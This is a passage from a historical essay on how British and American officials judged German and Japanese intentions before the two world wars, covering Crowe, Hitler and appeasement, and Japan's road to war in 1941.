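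These scholars often rely on different evidence. Tirpitz's plans and the record of December 1912 show German leaders discussing war with Britain or France long before 1914. The Russian and French archives show that German fears had some basis, and British files show how often officials in London repeated each other. These findings are compatible, because German leaders could be both frightened and ambitious, and a frightened government may start a war to escape a danger it thinks is growing. The harder disagreement is about how to infer what the state intended. Fischer's supporters rely on what generals and admirals said in private. Their critics want evidence of a decision, and clear decisions were rare in Berlin, where the Kaiser, the chancellor, the army and the navy often pursued different policies.

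### Was Crowe right?

Crowe's second hypothesis about German aims in 1907 has held up better than his first. The records show that German leaders wanted more than they had and built a fleet to extract it from Britain, but had no agreed plan for dominating Europe. On the three-step scale, they were opportunistic, with some expansionists among them. Crowe deserves credit for not claiming more certainty than he had. Although he compared Germany to a blackmailer, he called the choice between his two hypotheses difficult.

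Crowe was also right that drift could turn into something worse, though a good part of his reasoning was wrong. In July 1914 German leaders accepted the risk of a war that would have made them masters of the continent if they had won it quickly. Crowe had expected the danger to come from colonial extortion and the Prussian spirit, but the war began in the Balkans, and one of the strongest arguments for it in Berlin was that Russia would soon be too powerful to fight. By then Britain and Germany had made progress on their colonial disputes, drafting a new agreement on Portugal's colonies in 1913 and one on the Baghdad railway in June 1914. Sanderson had correctly predicted that Germany would pursue its overseas aims less offensively over time, but he wrongly inferred from this that it was unlikely to fight.

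Fleury and James, in Classics of Strategy, describe two traditions of writing about Crowe. One presents him as an unheeded prophet, and the other as a man whose hostility made his prophecies come true. One German historian called him the "evil spirit" of the Foreign Office. The order of events counts against the stronger version of that charge. Tirpitz designed his fleet in 1897 and the German parliament approved the enlarged plan in 1900, years before the entente or Crowe's 1907 memorandum, so British suspicion of the kind he expressed there cannot explain why the fleet existed.

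Each British step after 1904 was a reasonable answer to the German fleet or to German threats against France, but Germans who believed that Britain was encircling them saw each one as confirmation. That belief may help to explain the supplementary navy laws of 1908 and 1912 and the Kaiser's rage at Haldane's warning. The two countries were in a spiral, though it began with a German plan to put pressure on Britain. Crowe was right that German hostility had given the entente its anti-German character, but he did not ask how the entente was affecting Germany.

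## British readings of Hitler's Germany, 1933–1939

Crowe had to infer German aims from a list of colonial quarrels. The officials who judged Germany after 1933 had more direct evidence, because Adolf Hitler had described his aims in *Mein Kampf* in the mid-1920s. They had to decide whether he still meant what he had written now that he was chancellor.

### Rumbold and Phipps on *Mein Kampf*

Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, thought that Hitler meant what he had written in *Mein Kampf*. He summarised the book for London in a despatch of 26 April 1933, when Hitler had been in office for less than three months. The despatch opens *The German Danger* (1936), the Cabinet's secret collection of embassy reports. According to his summary, Hitler believed that a race that stopped fighting would die out. He wanted more land in Europe, mainly from Russia and the Baltic states,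 and no longer cared about overseas colonies. Germany was to take on its enemies one at a time, and its only possible allies were Britain and Italy.

Rumbold also explained why a man with such plans kept talking about peace. He said Hitler had written Mein Kampf when he was far enough from power to be candid, and guessed that he would now gladly suppress every copy. The situation reminded Rumbold of Tirpitz, who had needed to keep the British calm until his fleet was out of danger. A government that meant to rearm on land would also need several quiet years, so Rumbold told London to expect repeated promises of peace. If he was right, those promises would be little evidence of what Hitler intended.

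A theory that expects an aggressor to talk peacefully is hard to refute, but Rumbold had other evidence for his. His military attaché had described new schemes to give Germans some military training from the age of twelve. The government had closed the left-wing newspapers that might have exposed secret arms production. It had also begun to persecute the Jews, which suggested to Rumbold that Hitler would drop parts of his programme only under strong opposition. Rumbold still said it was uncertain how far Hitler would go and did not rule out that "saner counsels" might prevail.

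His successor, Sir Eric Phipps, also read *Mein Kampf* but was less sure of Hitler's intentions. On 14 October 1933 Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference and announced that it would leave the League of Nations. Phipps listened to Hitler's broadcast that day and was struck by how sincere he sounded, but remembered that the Bavarian government had accused Hitler of breaking his word of honour in 1923. In November Phipps wrote that Hitler himself might not know how far he still held the views in *Mein Kampf*, but that he had not changed his mind about the Jews or Austria.

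Phipps then argued that Britain could not treat Hitler solely as the author of *Mein Kampf*, because doing so would logically commit it to preventive war. He suggested that Britain instead get Hitler to sign an agreement, which "by some odd kink in his mental make-up" he might even keep. This is a poor way to judge a rival's intentions, because the prospect of preventive war was a good reason to seek more evidence about Hitler but did not show that he had changed.

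### Naming Germany as the enemy

In November 1933 the Cabinet set up the Defence Requirements Committee, a group of service chiefs and senior officials, to find out what the armed forces needed after a decade of cuts. In February 1934 the committee named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" against which Britain should plan for the long term. Germany was still weak. An official review, The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935), records 234 German military aircraft then known to London. The committee was judging what Germany might do after rearming. Ministers accepted its ranking but cut the cost, as Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded them to halve the money for the army and spend more on the air force at home.

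Planners can call a state the most dangerous potential enemy without believing that it is determined to expand. According to Yarhi-Milo, most British decision-makers concluded from Germany's departure from the League that it wanted limited changes, namely some territory in central and eastern Europe and the return of some colonies. They considered Hitler opportunistic on the three-step scale, and believed him when he said that he wanted only the Rhineland in the west, the German border region where the Treaty of Versailles barred German troops.

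Robert Vansittart, the most senior civil servant in the Foreign Office, disagreed. In April 1934 he urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", who he thought were giving plainer warnings than before 1914. By the middle of the year he had concluded that Hitler was determined to change the order in eastern Europe soon. He cited Hitler's writings and the daily German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. Much of this was only talk, but a leader who wanted peace had little reason to talk this way, since preparing his own people for war made his promises to foreigners harder to believe.

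Winston Churchill, who was out of office, judged Germany's intentions more by its weapons. In a 1935 speech published by the International Churchill Society, he inferred from the forces Germany was building that it meant to dominate Europe, and he called German ascendancy in the air an accomplished fact. The British Chiefs of Staff still thought the Allies were stronger, and Hitler had exaggerated that spring when he claimed to have matched the British air force. Churchill was right about German aims, but he reached his conclusion partly because he believed inflated figures.

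On 17 January 1936 the new foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, circulated the Berlin reports to the Cabinet. In his covering note he wrote that Hitler was following "pre-ordained lines" towards destroying the peace settlement and making Germany the dominant power in Europe. He thought only the form and direction of German expansion were in doubt. He concluded that Britain had to rearm faster and should consider whether it could still reach a safe and honourable arrangement with Hitler, though he did not think this would be easy.

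Seven weeks later German troops entered the Rhineland. Eden and Vansittart took this as a sign that Germany was determined to change the existing order and would not respect its treaties. Chamberlain and other ministers, who had received the same reports from Berlin, still believed that German aims were limited.

### Munich and Prague

Chamberlain became prime minister in May 1937, and Germany annexed Austria the following March. That month he told a Cabinet committee that Hitler would not want to seize all of Czechoslovakia, reasoning that Hitler aimed to unite the Germans in one state rather than rule other peoples. To his credit, this prediction was clear enough for events to refute. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin since 1937, had also set a test. He would not believe that Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it renounced the 1935 agreement that limited its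 navy. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, but by then Chamberlain's prediction had already failed.

Until 1939 Hitler's territorial moves fitted Chamberlain's theory that he had limited aims fairly well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister in early 1936 thought it 80% likely that Hitler wanted only to unite the Germans and 20% likely that he wanted to dominate Europe. Both theories predict that Hitler would reoccupy the Rhineland, absorb Austria and claim the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. If they predict these moves about equally, the minister is still at 80% after all three. If Hitler then occupies the Czech lands as well, and this is twenty times as likely if he wants to dominate Europe, the odds of limited aims fall from 4:1 to 1:5, and the minister's confidence in them drops to about 17%.

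That defence is fair if we consider only which territory Hitler took, but Chamberlain also had *Mein Kampf*, the reports from Berlin and Hitler's manner of negotiating to go on.

During the crisis over the Sudetenland borderlands in September 1938, Chamberlain flew to Germany three times. After the first meeting, he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but also had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told ministers he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. He thought the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth when he called the Sudeten issue a racial one. Some of his colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence.

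At the second meeting Hitler raised his terms and demanded an almost immediate military occupation. Lord Halifax, Eden's successor as foreign secretary, told the Cabinet that Hitler had given nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war. Chamberlain called Halifax's change of mind "a horrible blow". Hitler's manner had changed Halifax's view of him, since the territory in dispute was much the same as before. At Munich, on 30 September, Britain, France and Italy agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland, on a slightly slower timetable than Hitler had demanded. Three weeks later he ordered his forces to prepare to destroy what was left of Czechoslovakia.

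In the winter of 1938–39, London received intelligence reports that Hitler was thinking of attacking in the west and no longer wanted good relations with Britain. Halifax thought there were too many to ignore, and in December the Foreign Office concluded that Hitler now saw Britain as his main enemy. Hitler was not preparing an attack in the west, but the false reports helped ministers understand his aims better. Chamberlain doubted the reports and preferred even less reliable evidence, the optimistic letters of Henderson, who was relying on Hitler's personal assurances. On 9 March 1939 Henderson wrote that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. German troops occupied Prague six days later.

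On 18 March 1939 Chamberlain admitted to the Cabinet that they had been wrong to assume, until a week before, that the dictators' aims were limited. He said no one could now rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. Halifax spoke of a German attempt at world domination. Sir Alexander Cadogan, Vansittart's successor, wrote that things were turning out "as Van predicted and as I never believed" they would. Before the end of the month Britain promised to help Poland if Germany threatened its independence. In the *Anglo-Polish communiqué issued on April 6, 1939* (1939), the two governments announced that they would replace this promise with a permanent agreement binding them both.

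### What each observer looked at

Yarhi-Milo used the British files to find out which signs of German intentions each observer took seriously. She expected military intelligence staffs, unlike political leaders, to rely on the things they routinely counted.

| Observer | Signs relied on most | Reading before Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Vansittart | Hitler's writings, German speeches and teaching, Germany's past conduct | Expansionist from 1934 |
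| Henderson | Personal assurances from Hitler and other leading Germans | No hostile intentions towards Britain |
| Chamberlain | His meetings with Hitler, private promises, Henderson's reports | Opportunistic, with limited aims |
| Halifax | A meeting with Hitler in 1937; later, Hitler's conduct over the Sudetenland and secret reports | Limited aims until September 1938, then ready to use force against Britain and its allies |
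| Chiefs of Staff | The pace of German rearmament and the military balance | More hostile as Germany grew stronger, but unlikely to fight before it was ready |

Yarhi-Milo found that Germany's rearmament alerted British ministers to a danger and narrowed their choices, but that they did not use it as their main evidence of what Hitler wanted. If governments infer a rival's intentions from its weapons, ministers should have done so in this case, because Germany went from being much weaker than Britain to being stronger in a few years.

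German actions affected ministers more, but ministers disagreed about what those actions meant, and their views on the Rhineland largely followed their earlier opinions of Germany. They finally agreed after Germany occupied Prague. Yarhi-Milo notes that the occupation also humiliated Chamberlain and Henderson personally, because Hitler had broken promises he had made to each of them. The case therefore cannot show whether a costly act would have persuaded Chamberlain without the insult.

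The Chiefs of Staff judged Germany's intentions by its weapons and expected it to fight when its forces were ready. In late 1937 they thought the German generals were unlikely to consider a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin more accurately predicted in November 1938 that war would come in the autumn of 1939, because the German army would then be at its most efficient.

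The Chiefs' low opinion of German readiness had some basis. Ludwig Beck, the German army's chief of staff, resigned in August 1938 because he expected a war over Czechoslovakia to end in disaster. But the Chiefs wrongly assumed that Hitler would wait until his generals felt ready. The Chiefs may have focused so narrowly on military readiness partly because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence.

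### Misjudgment or buying time?

The traditional explanation of appeasement is that Chamberlain misjudged Hitler and thought concessions would satisfy him. Ripsman and Levy (2008) reject this in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*. They define appeasement as a series of one-sided concessions meant to avoid war, at least for a while, and distinguish three purposes: to remove a rival's grievances for good, to calm a lesser rival in order to concentrate on a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. They argue that Britain was mainly buying time. By the Rhineland crisis of 1936, British leaders believed the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour, and they expected rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. On this account, those leaders understood the danger from Hitler and expected to have to fight him eventually.

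A good deal of evidence supports this. Ministers had read Rumbold's despatch and Eden's note. Vansittart wrote in December 1936 that the Foreign Office had to hold the situation until at least 1939, to give the armed forces time. A year later the Chiefs of Staff, who feared a war with Germany, Italy and Japan together, asked for diplomacy that would reduce the number of Britain's enemies. On 20 September 1938, between Chamberlain's first two visits to Hitler, the defence official Hastings Ismay advised that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight it in six to twelve months.

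Britain also spent the time rearming. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* reports that spending on the armed services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39. The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* defends Chamberlain partly on the ground that almost every important figure in government knew by the late 1930s that Britain had to spend more on defence. But the spending does not show that the government expected war, because a government may prepare for a war it does not expect.

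Chamberlain's use of the time he gained is better evidence. If he had gone to Munich to postpone a war he thought was coming, he should have come home eager to arm faster. But on 31 October 1938 he complained to the Cabinet that there was a "false emphasis" on rearmament, as though Munich had made a larger programme necessary. He wanted to complete the existing programmes and hoped for an agreement to limit arms. After Prague, he told his Cabinet colleagues in private that they had been assuming Hitler's aims were limited. He had no obvious reason to say this if they had been expecting war all along.

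Sir Horace Wilson was Chamberlain's closest adviser, and Peden's *Sir Horace Wilson and Appeasement* concludes that Wilson did much to help Chamberlain pursue his foreign policy. In old age, Wilson told the historian Martin Gilbert that the aim had been to avoid war altogether, never just to postpone it. This is imperfect evidence because he was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but it is more credible because he rejected the more flattering explanation that they had been buying time.

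The dates also pose a problem for Ripsman and Levy's argument. They think British leaders already believed in March 1936 that the balance favoured Germany, but Yarhi-Milo finds that British military and intelligence officials began to rate German forces as superior only by that autumn. If ministers shared the officials' view, a belief that Germany was already stronger cannot explain why they accepted the occupation of the Rhineland. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) took up the argument with Ripsman and Levy in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*.

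The best evidence that Britain was buying time comes from Vansittart and the military advisers, while the best evidence that it misjudged Hitler comes from Chamberlain. Chamberlain hoped concessions would bring lasting peace and wanted some protection in case they failed. The people around him could support the same concessions for a different reason. In *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, Gibbs finds that the Chiefs of Staff substantially supported appeasement and that Chamberlain did not have to bully the Cabinet or Parliament into it. Chamberlain's mistake about Hitler therefore explains why he trusted the Munich settlement, but it cannot by itself explain why Britain agreed to it.

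### What Hitler wanted

German records make it possible to check these readings. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler spoke to his military commanders over dinner. *Hitler's Comments at a Dinner with the Chiefs of the Army*, a set of notes published by German History in Documents and Images, records him saying that only struggle could save Germany and that everything else must come second to this idea. He added that the best use of Germany's regained strength would probably be to conquer living space in the east. Twelve weeks later, Rumbold reached much the same conclusion from reading *Mein Kampf*, which was on sale in Germany.

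The most famous evidence is the Hossbach memorandum, a record of a meeting on 5 November 1937 between Hitler, his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the three armed services. Hitler told them that Germany could get the space it needed only by force and should act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its rivals would be catching up by then. He said Germany should act sooner if civil strife or a war with Italy tied France down. He wanted to take Austria and Czechoslovakia first, and he spoke of forcing three million people to leave the two countries. He also thought Britain, and probably France, had already written off the Czechs.

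Chamberlain was wrong in March 1938 when he said that seizing all of Czechoslovakia could not be Hitler's policy. Hitler had described that policy to his commanders at a conference in November 1937. Halifax's impressions were even less reliable. He met Hitler two weeks after the conference and told the Cabinet that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure". This was roughly true if "immediate" meant the next few months, but it gave ministers no idea of what Hitler planned.

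The memorandum has limits as evidence. Hitler's adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote it five days after the meeting, Hitler never approved the text, and only a copy of a copy survives. The service chiefs had come to argue about scarce steel, so Hitler may have been trying to hurry them along. He also did not lay out the course of events that followed. The Mediterranean war he imagined never took place, and he did not propose the 1939 attack on Poland that began the war.

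A. J. P. Taylor exploited these weaknesses in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). He dismissed much of what Hitler said at the conference as daydreaming and thought its real purpose was to win over conservatives who opposed faster rearmament. In Taylor's view, Hitler wanted what earlier German statesmen had wanted, to make Germany the strongest power in Europe, and he waited for others to give him opportunities. Taylor argued that the Austrian chancellor brought on the 1938 crisis over Austria by calling a vote on independence, and that Chamberlain himself hurried the Czechoslovak crisis along. He called the war of 1939 a mistake, caused by diplomatic blunders on both sides. If he was right, Chamberlain's reading of Hitler as an opportunist was better than Vansittart's.

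Hugh Trevor-Roper replied to Taylor that Hitler had repeatedly described the same eastern empire, from *Mein Kampf* to his wartime conversations, and had tried to conquer it. Tim Mason objected that Taylor had relied on diplomatic papers and so missed how much Nazi ideology and the economy were pushing Germany towards war. Alan Bullock accepted that Hitler improvised but thought he was pursuing a fixed aim.

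Bullock's answer fits the evidence best. In December 1937, a few weeks after the November conference, the German armed forces rewrote their plan for Czechoslovakia as a plan of attack, which is hard to explain if Hitler had only been daydreaming. Taylor was right that Hitler had no timetable, but that does not mean Hitler's aims were limited or that he would have stopped when opportunities ran out.

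The disagreement also shows a weakness in the three-step scale. An expansionist who waits for easy gains behaves exactly like an opportunist while gains remain easy. They remained easy from 1936 to 1938, so observers could not tell from Hitler's successes what he would do when gains became harder. They became slightly harder at Munich, because Britain had mobilised its fleet, and Hitler settled for an agreement, as an opportunist would have. However, Hjalmar Schacht, his former economics minister, later testified that he heard Hitler complain that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague.

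### Hitler's misjudgment of Britain

Hitler planned to attack Poland in late August 1939 and expected Britain and France to stay out. On 22 August he told his commanders that he had seen the British and French leaders at Munich and that they were "little worms". The next day his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed a pact with the Soviet Union that left Poland with no great power nearby to help it.

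Hitler had some reason to doubt Britain's final warning. Britain had protested and then given way over the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland. In 1937 Halifax had told him that Britain would accept changes in central Europe if they came about peacefully. Britain had only a small army and no practical means of defending Poland, and as late as July 1939 Wilson was discussing a possible Anglo-German settlement with a German official. Hitler's doubts are roughly what the deterrence model predicts.

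In a letter that Henderson delivered on 23 August 1939, Chamberlain recalled the claim that Britain could have averted the war of 1914 by making its position clearer, and told Hitler that there would be no such misunderstanding this time. Two days later Britain signed its alliance with Poland, and Mussolini let Hitler know that Italy was not ready to fight. Hitler called off the attack on Poland a few hours before it was due to begin.

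He then spent several days trying to separate Britain from Poland, and ordered the attack again for 1 September. By then he had Chamberlain's letter and knew of the treaty, so he can hardly have thought Britain was certain to stay out. The historian Adam Tooze argues that Hitler had reason to accept the risk, because British and French rearmament was about to turn the balance against him. If so, his decision was as much a gamble as a mistake, though he seems to have expected to win it. According to his interpreter, Paul Schmidt, when the British ultimatum arrived on 3 September, Hitler sat in silence for a while and then asked Ribbentrop, "What now?"

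## American and British readings of Japan, 1931–1941

No single person decided Japanese policy. The heads of the army and navy answered to the emperor rather than the prime minister, and either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. American and British officials therefore had to decide whom in Tokyo to watch before they could say what Japan wanted. British ministers did not have this problem with Germany, where by 1939 Hitler decided policy himself.

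### Whose intention counted in Manchuria

Japan owned a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and guarded it with a garrison called the Kwantung Army. On the night of 18 September 1931, some of the army's officers blew up a short stretch of the track near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers, and began to occupy Manchuria's main cities. Kijuro Shidehara, Japan's foreign minister, favoured good relations with the Western powers and had not ordered any of this.

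Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, distinguished Japan's cabinet from its army. In the State Department's *Memorandum Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Debuchi)* (1931), he wrote that Washington was confident the Japanese government had not intended to call its treaties into question, but that "an arm of the Japanese Government" now controlled South Manchuria. In a telegram of 24 September 1931 he described Tokyo as "honestly trying to extricate itself", and he opposed an outside inquiry because it would make things harder for the civilians. *America and the Manchurian Affair*, The Spectator's 1936 review of Stimson's book, quotes his policy, which was to "help Shidehara, who is on the right side".

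Nelson Johnson, the American minister in China, reached the opposite conclusion within four days of the attack. According to *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932*, an official American account, he reported that it was a long-planned act of aggression and that he had found no evidence that minor or irresponsible officials were behind it. Each man was half right, since the attack was carefully planned, but by staff officers in Manchuria, not the cabinet.

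Stimson expected the civilians to get the troops back to the railway, and on 30 September Japan accepted a League of Nations resolution to that effect. On 8 October Japanese aircraft bombed the city of Chinchow, and the General Staff announced that the troops would not withdraw. Stimson asked Shidehara to explain. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that Stimson read Shidehara's answer back to the Japanese ambassador, including a remark that the bombing was "a matter of no importance". The ambassador did not try to defend it. When the army took Tsitsihar, far to the north, on 18 November, Stimson concluded in his diary that the men running amok in the army now held power. The cabinet fell three weeks later.

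He had probably read Shidehara correctly, but this told him very little about where the Kwantung Army would be in a month. Defining a state's intentions as those of the people who decide its policy assumes that the same people control its troops. If they do not, even an honest minister's promise is weak evidence because he cannot keep it, and an observer has to ask who could order the next advance and who could stop it.

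The distinction between cabinet and army also faded, because later cabinets adopted what the army had done. In January 1933 the Japanese ambassador assured Stimson that Japan had no territorial ambitions south of the Great Wall. Stimson reminded him that he had said the same about Manchuria a year earlier. The ambassador replied that no cabinet that advocated a compromise on Manchuria could survive.

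### Grew's two judgments

In July 1937 a skirmish near Beijing grew into a full war between Japan and China. This time the cabinet of Prince Fumimaro Konoe backed the army, so there was much less reason to hope that the civilians would prevail. The United States recognised and aided the Chinese government of Chiang Kai-shek, and in July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan.

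Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo since 1932, had few illusions about the Japanese army, but he long preferred conciliation to sanctions. In July 1940 he was still corresponding with Washington about obstacles that Japan might remove. He changed his mind that summer, after Germany overran France and a relatively moderate cabinet fell in Tokyo. He explained his new view in a telegram on 12 September, which later became known as the "green light" telegram because he no longer objected to strong measures.

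Grew (1940), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, called Japan a predatory power that had become "frankly opportunist" and was trying to profit from the weakness of others. He thought only respect for America's potential strength had held Japan back, so a show of force, with the determination to use it if necessary, might preserve the existing order in the Pacific until the European war was decided. As evidence that Japan's government could be cautious, he noted that it had for the moment restrained the army from a headlong invasion of French Indochina. Later that September, Japanese troops entered northern Indochina and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy.

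But Grew made a separate judgment about how Japan would respond to pressure. He warned that the Japanese would treat an oil embargo as a sanction and would probably retaliate. He wrote that the risk depended less on the government's "careful calculations" than on the "do or die" temper of the army and navy, and that the most likely retaliation was a sudden attack the government had not authorised. Japan did attack suddenly, but Grew was wrong about how the decision would be made. The attack followed months of calculation, and the cabinet and the emperor approved it.

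Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's adviser on political relations, shared Grew's view of Japanese aims but not his worry about how Japan would respond. He thought the war in China had exhausted Japan and that it would back down if the United States stood firm. In his 1940 *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations (Hornbeck)*, he argued that the Chinese were war-weary, but no more so than the Japanese. The comparison was reasonable, but it did not follow that a weary government would give up the war's gains.

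### What the British expected

British planners had long assumed that Japan wanted Malaya, with its rubber and tin, and the naval base at Singapore. They had planned to send the main fleet to Singapore in a crisis. By the summer of 1940, with France defeated and Italy in the war, the Chiefs of Staff accepted that they had no fleet to spare.

In April 1941 Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, directed his planners to assume that Japan was unlikely to enter the war unless Germany successfully invaded Britain. He saw Japan as an opportunist that would wait for the British Empire to collapse. He was right that Tokyo followed the war in Europe closely, but his theory left out the possibility that Japan might attack because its own position was getting worse.

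British ministers also did not know which way Japan would turn. On 22 October 1941 the American ambassador in London telegraphed that his Soviet counterpart feared a Japanese attack on Siberia and that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, was disturbed as well. Churchill sent the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* to Singapore, hoping to make Japan's leaders hesitate. The ships arrived on 2 December, and Japanese aircraft sank both on 10 December.

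### From Indochina to the oil embargo

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, some Japanese leaders wanted to join the attack. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor at formal conferences, called it "the chance of a lifetime". But at an Imperial Conference on 2 July, a meeting where the emperor ratified major decisions, Japan's leaders decided to move south first. They would acquire bases in southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

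In the translations cited here, the policy Japan adopted on July 2, 1941 accepted the risk of war with Britain and America without yet deciding to start one. The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Reached Following the Imperial Conference of July 2, 1941* commits Japan to its "coprosperity sphere" in Greater East Asia however the world situation changed. Jeffrey Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, quotes a line from the same policy saying that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter the empire. Another translation, *Japanese Imperial Policy*, ties preparations for such a war to a breakdown of diplomacy.

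American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so the move into southern Indochina did not surprise Washington. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. According to Record, he described the freeze as a "noose around Japan's neck" to which he would give "a jerk now and then". He intended some oil to keep flowing, because he thought a complete embargo could provoke a Japanese attack on the Dutch East Indies.

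Under the freeze, Japanese importers needed an export licence from the State Department and then a Treasury permit to spend their frozen dollars. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and other officials who had wanted harsher sanctions controlled these procedures and refused every request. Roosevelt was away in August meeting Churchill at Placentia Bay, off Newfoundland, and on Record's account he learned only afterwards that all oil exports had stopped. He let the embargo stand. Record suggests he may have feared looking weak, thought war was coming anyway, or needed the hardliners' support for his policy in Europe.

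As in Manchuria, subordinates went further than their government had decided to go, and the government then adopted the result. Roosevelt, unlike Shidehara, could have reversed the policy with an order, which makes him more responsible for it. But ministers in Tokyo could see only that no oil was arriving.

Japan imported 90% of its oil, and 75–80% of those imports came from the United States, so about 70% of its supply depended on American permission. The Dutch East Indies were the only other convenient source large enough to meet its needs. According to Record, Japan's stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and much less if its forces began major operations. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, told the September conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even if civilian use was strictly controlled. These estimates differ, but each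 implied a date after which the navy could not fight.

### Three months of decisions

At a second Imperial Conference on 6 September, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano (1941), said in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* that stocks of oil and other materials were shrinking every day while American forces in the region grew. He expected that Japan would find it hard to oppose those forces by the second half of 1942. He admitted that Japan could neither subdue the United States by invasion nor break its will to fight. He proposed to seize strategic points and resources quickly and build a position that could endure a long war, after which the outcome would depend on national strength and events elsewhere in the world. He also told the conference, "We must avoid any war which can be avoided."

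The conference resolved that Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October, according to the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. Konoe had meanwhile proposed to meet Roosevelt in person. In a September memorandum, Hornbeck objected that a meeting would have to produce an agreement, and that any agreement would be too general to reflect a real meeting of minds. He was probably right that the text would be too general, but he gave less weight to what might happen in Tokyo if Konoe had no agreement to present. Konoe resigned in mid-October, and General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, replaced him.

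Tojo's government reviewed the question for a week. *Conclusions Reached After Study of The Outline for the Execution* (1941) predicted that the European war would probably be long, so officials were not simply counting on a quick German victory. On 5 November a third Imperial Conference approved war in early December unless diplomats reached a settlement by the end of November. Japan would offer to advance no further than Indochina in return for normal trade, guaranteed oil, help in obtaining supplies from the Dutch East Indies, and a free hand in China. Record thinks Roosevelt could not have accepted these terms.

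Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, considered offering Japan a three-month truce with a limited supply of oil. He dropped the idea after protests from China, doubts from Churchill and reports of Japanese troopships moving south. On 26 November he gave Japan's envoys the *Outline of Proposed Basis for Agreement Between the United States and Japan* (1941), now known as the Hull note, which called on Japan to withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. The State Department's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941) records that the envoy Saburo Kurusu, after reading the note, asked whether it was the American answer to Japan's proposal for a temporary arrangement.

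Hull's note was marked "tentative and without commitment" and set no deadline, but the Japanese government took it as an ultimatum. The carriers that would attack Pearl Harbor had already sailed, although the government could still have recalled them. The emperor approved war on 1 December.

On 27 November Hornbeck expressed his belief in firmness as odds, offering five to one that the two countries would not be at war by 15 December and even money that they would not be by 1 March. The first bet has made him a standard example of bad forecasting, which is a little unfair, because five to one still implies a 17% chance of war within three weeks, and the second bet implies an even chance within about three months. But he was too confident about December, given the evidence available. American officials had already read a message in which Tokyo told its envoys that after 29 November things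 would happen automatically, and on the day he wrote, the armed forces sent a war warning to their Pacific commanders.

### How Tokyo read Washington

Japanese leaders believed that the United States would never accept their empire and would respond to any concession by asking for another. A paper prepared for the September conference called war between the two countries historically inevitable. It predicted that if Japan gave way, America would demand more and more until the empire lay "prostrate at the feet of the United States". Eyre Crowe had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1907.

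Japan's leaders had some grounds for their reading of Hull's note. Washington had never recognised the puppet state that Japan set up in Manchuria, and the note did not say whether "China" included it. Hara told his colleagues that yielding would mean surrendering the gains of every war since the 1890s. In July the immediate American concern had been southern Indochina, but by November Japan also had to withdraw from China to get oil. An American could answer that Hull had been asking Japan to respect China's territorial integrity since the talks began in the spring. But Japan now had to accept that principle or run out of fuel.

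Japan's demands also reflected a fear of encirclement. The September decision, in the University of Virginia Law Library's copy, required Britain and America not to acquire military rights in Thailand, the Dutch East Indies, China or the Soviet Far East. Japan made this demand just after moving its own troops into Indochina, but the fear was probably real. Each side also took steps to restrain the other, with disappointing results.

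| Step | What its makers wanted | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|
| American fleet stays at Pearl Harbor, 1940 | To discourage a Japanese move into South-East Asia | Admiral Yamamoto noticed that the fleet was now within Japan's reach |
| Tripartite Pact, September 1940 | To keep America out by threatening it with war in two oceans | Washington saw a joint German and Japanese plan of conquest |
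| Long-range bombers sent to the Philippines, 1941 | To make an attack southwards look too dangerous | A reason to strike before the force was ready |

Japan's leaders wrongly believed that Roosevelt wanted a war in the Pacific. He and the heads of his army and navy all regarded Germany as the greater danger and wanted to avoid war with Japan. American officials overestimated how closely Japan worked with Germany. Hitler did not tell the Japanese that he was about to invade the Soviet Union, and they did not tell him about their plan to attack Pearl Harbor.

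It is harder to judge whether the Japanese navy was right to insist that Britain and America were inseparable, so that an attack on Malaya would bring in the United States. In early December Roosevelt privately promised the British ambassador armed support. But only Congress could declare war, and in August the House of Representatives had extended conscription by a single vote. Roosevelt worried that Japan would attack only British and Dutch colonies and leave him unable to respond. The navy understood his intention but paid too little attention to whether he could carry it out, much as Stimson had done with Shidehara.

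### Right about aims, wrong about the response

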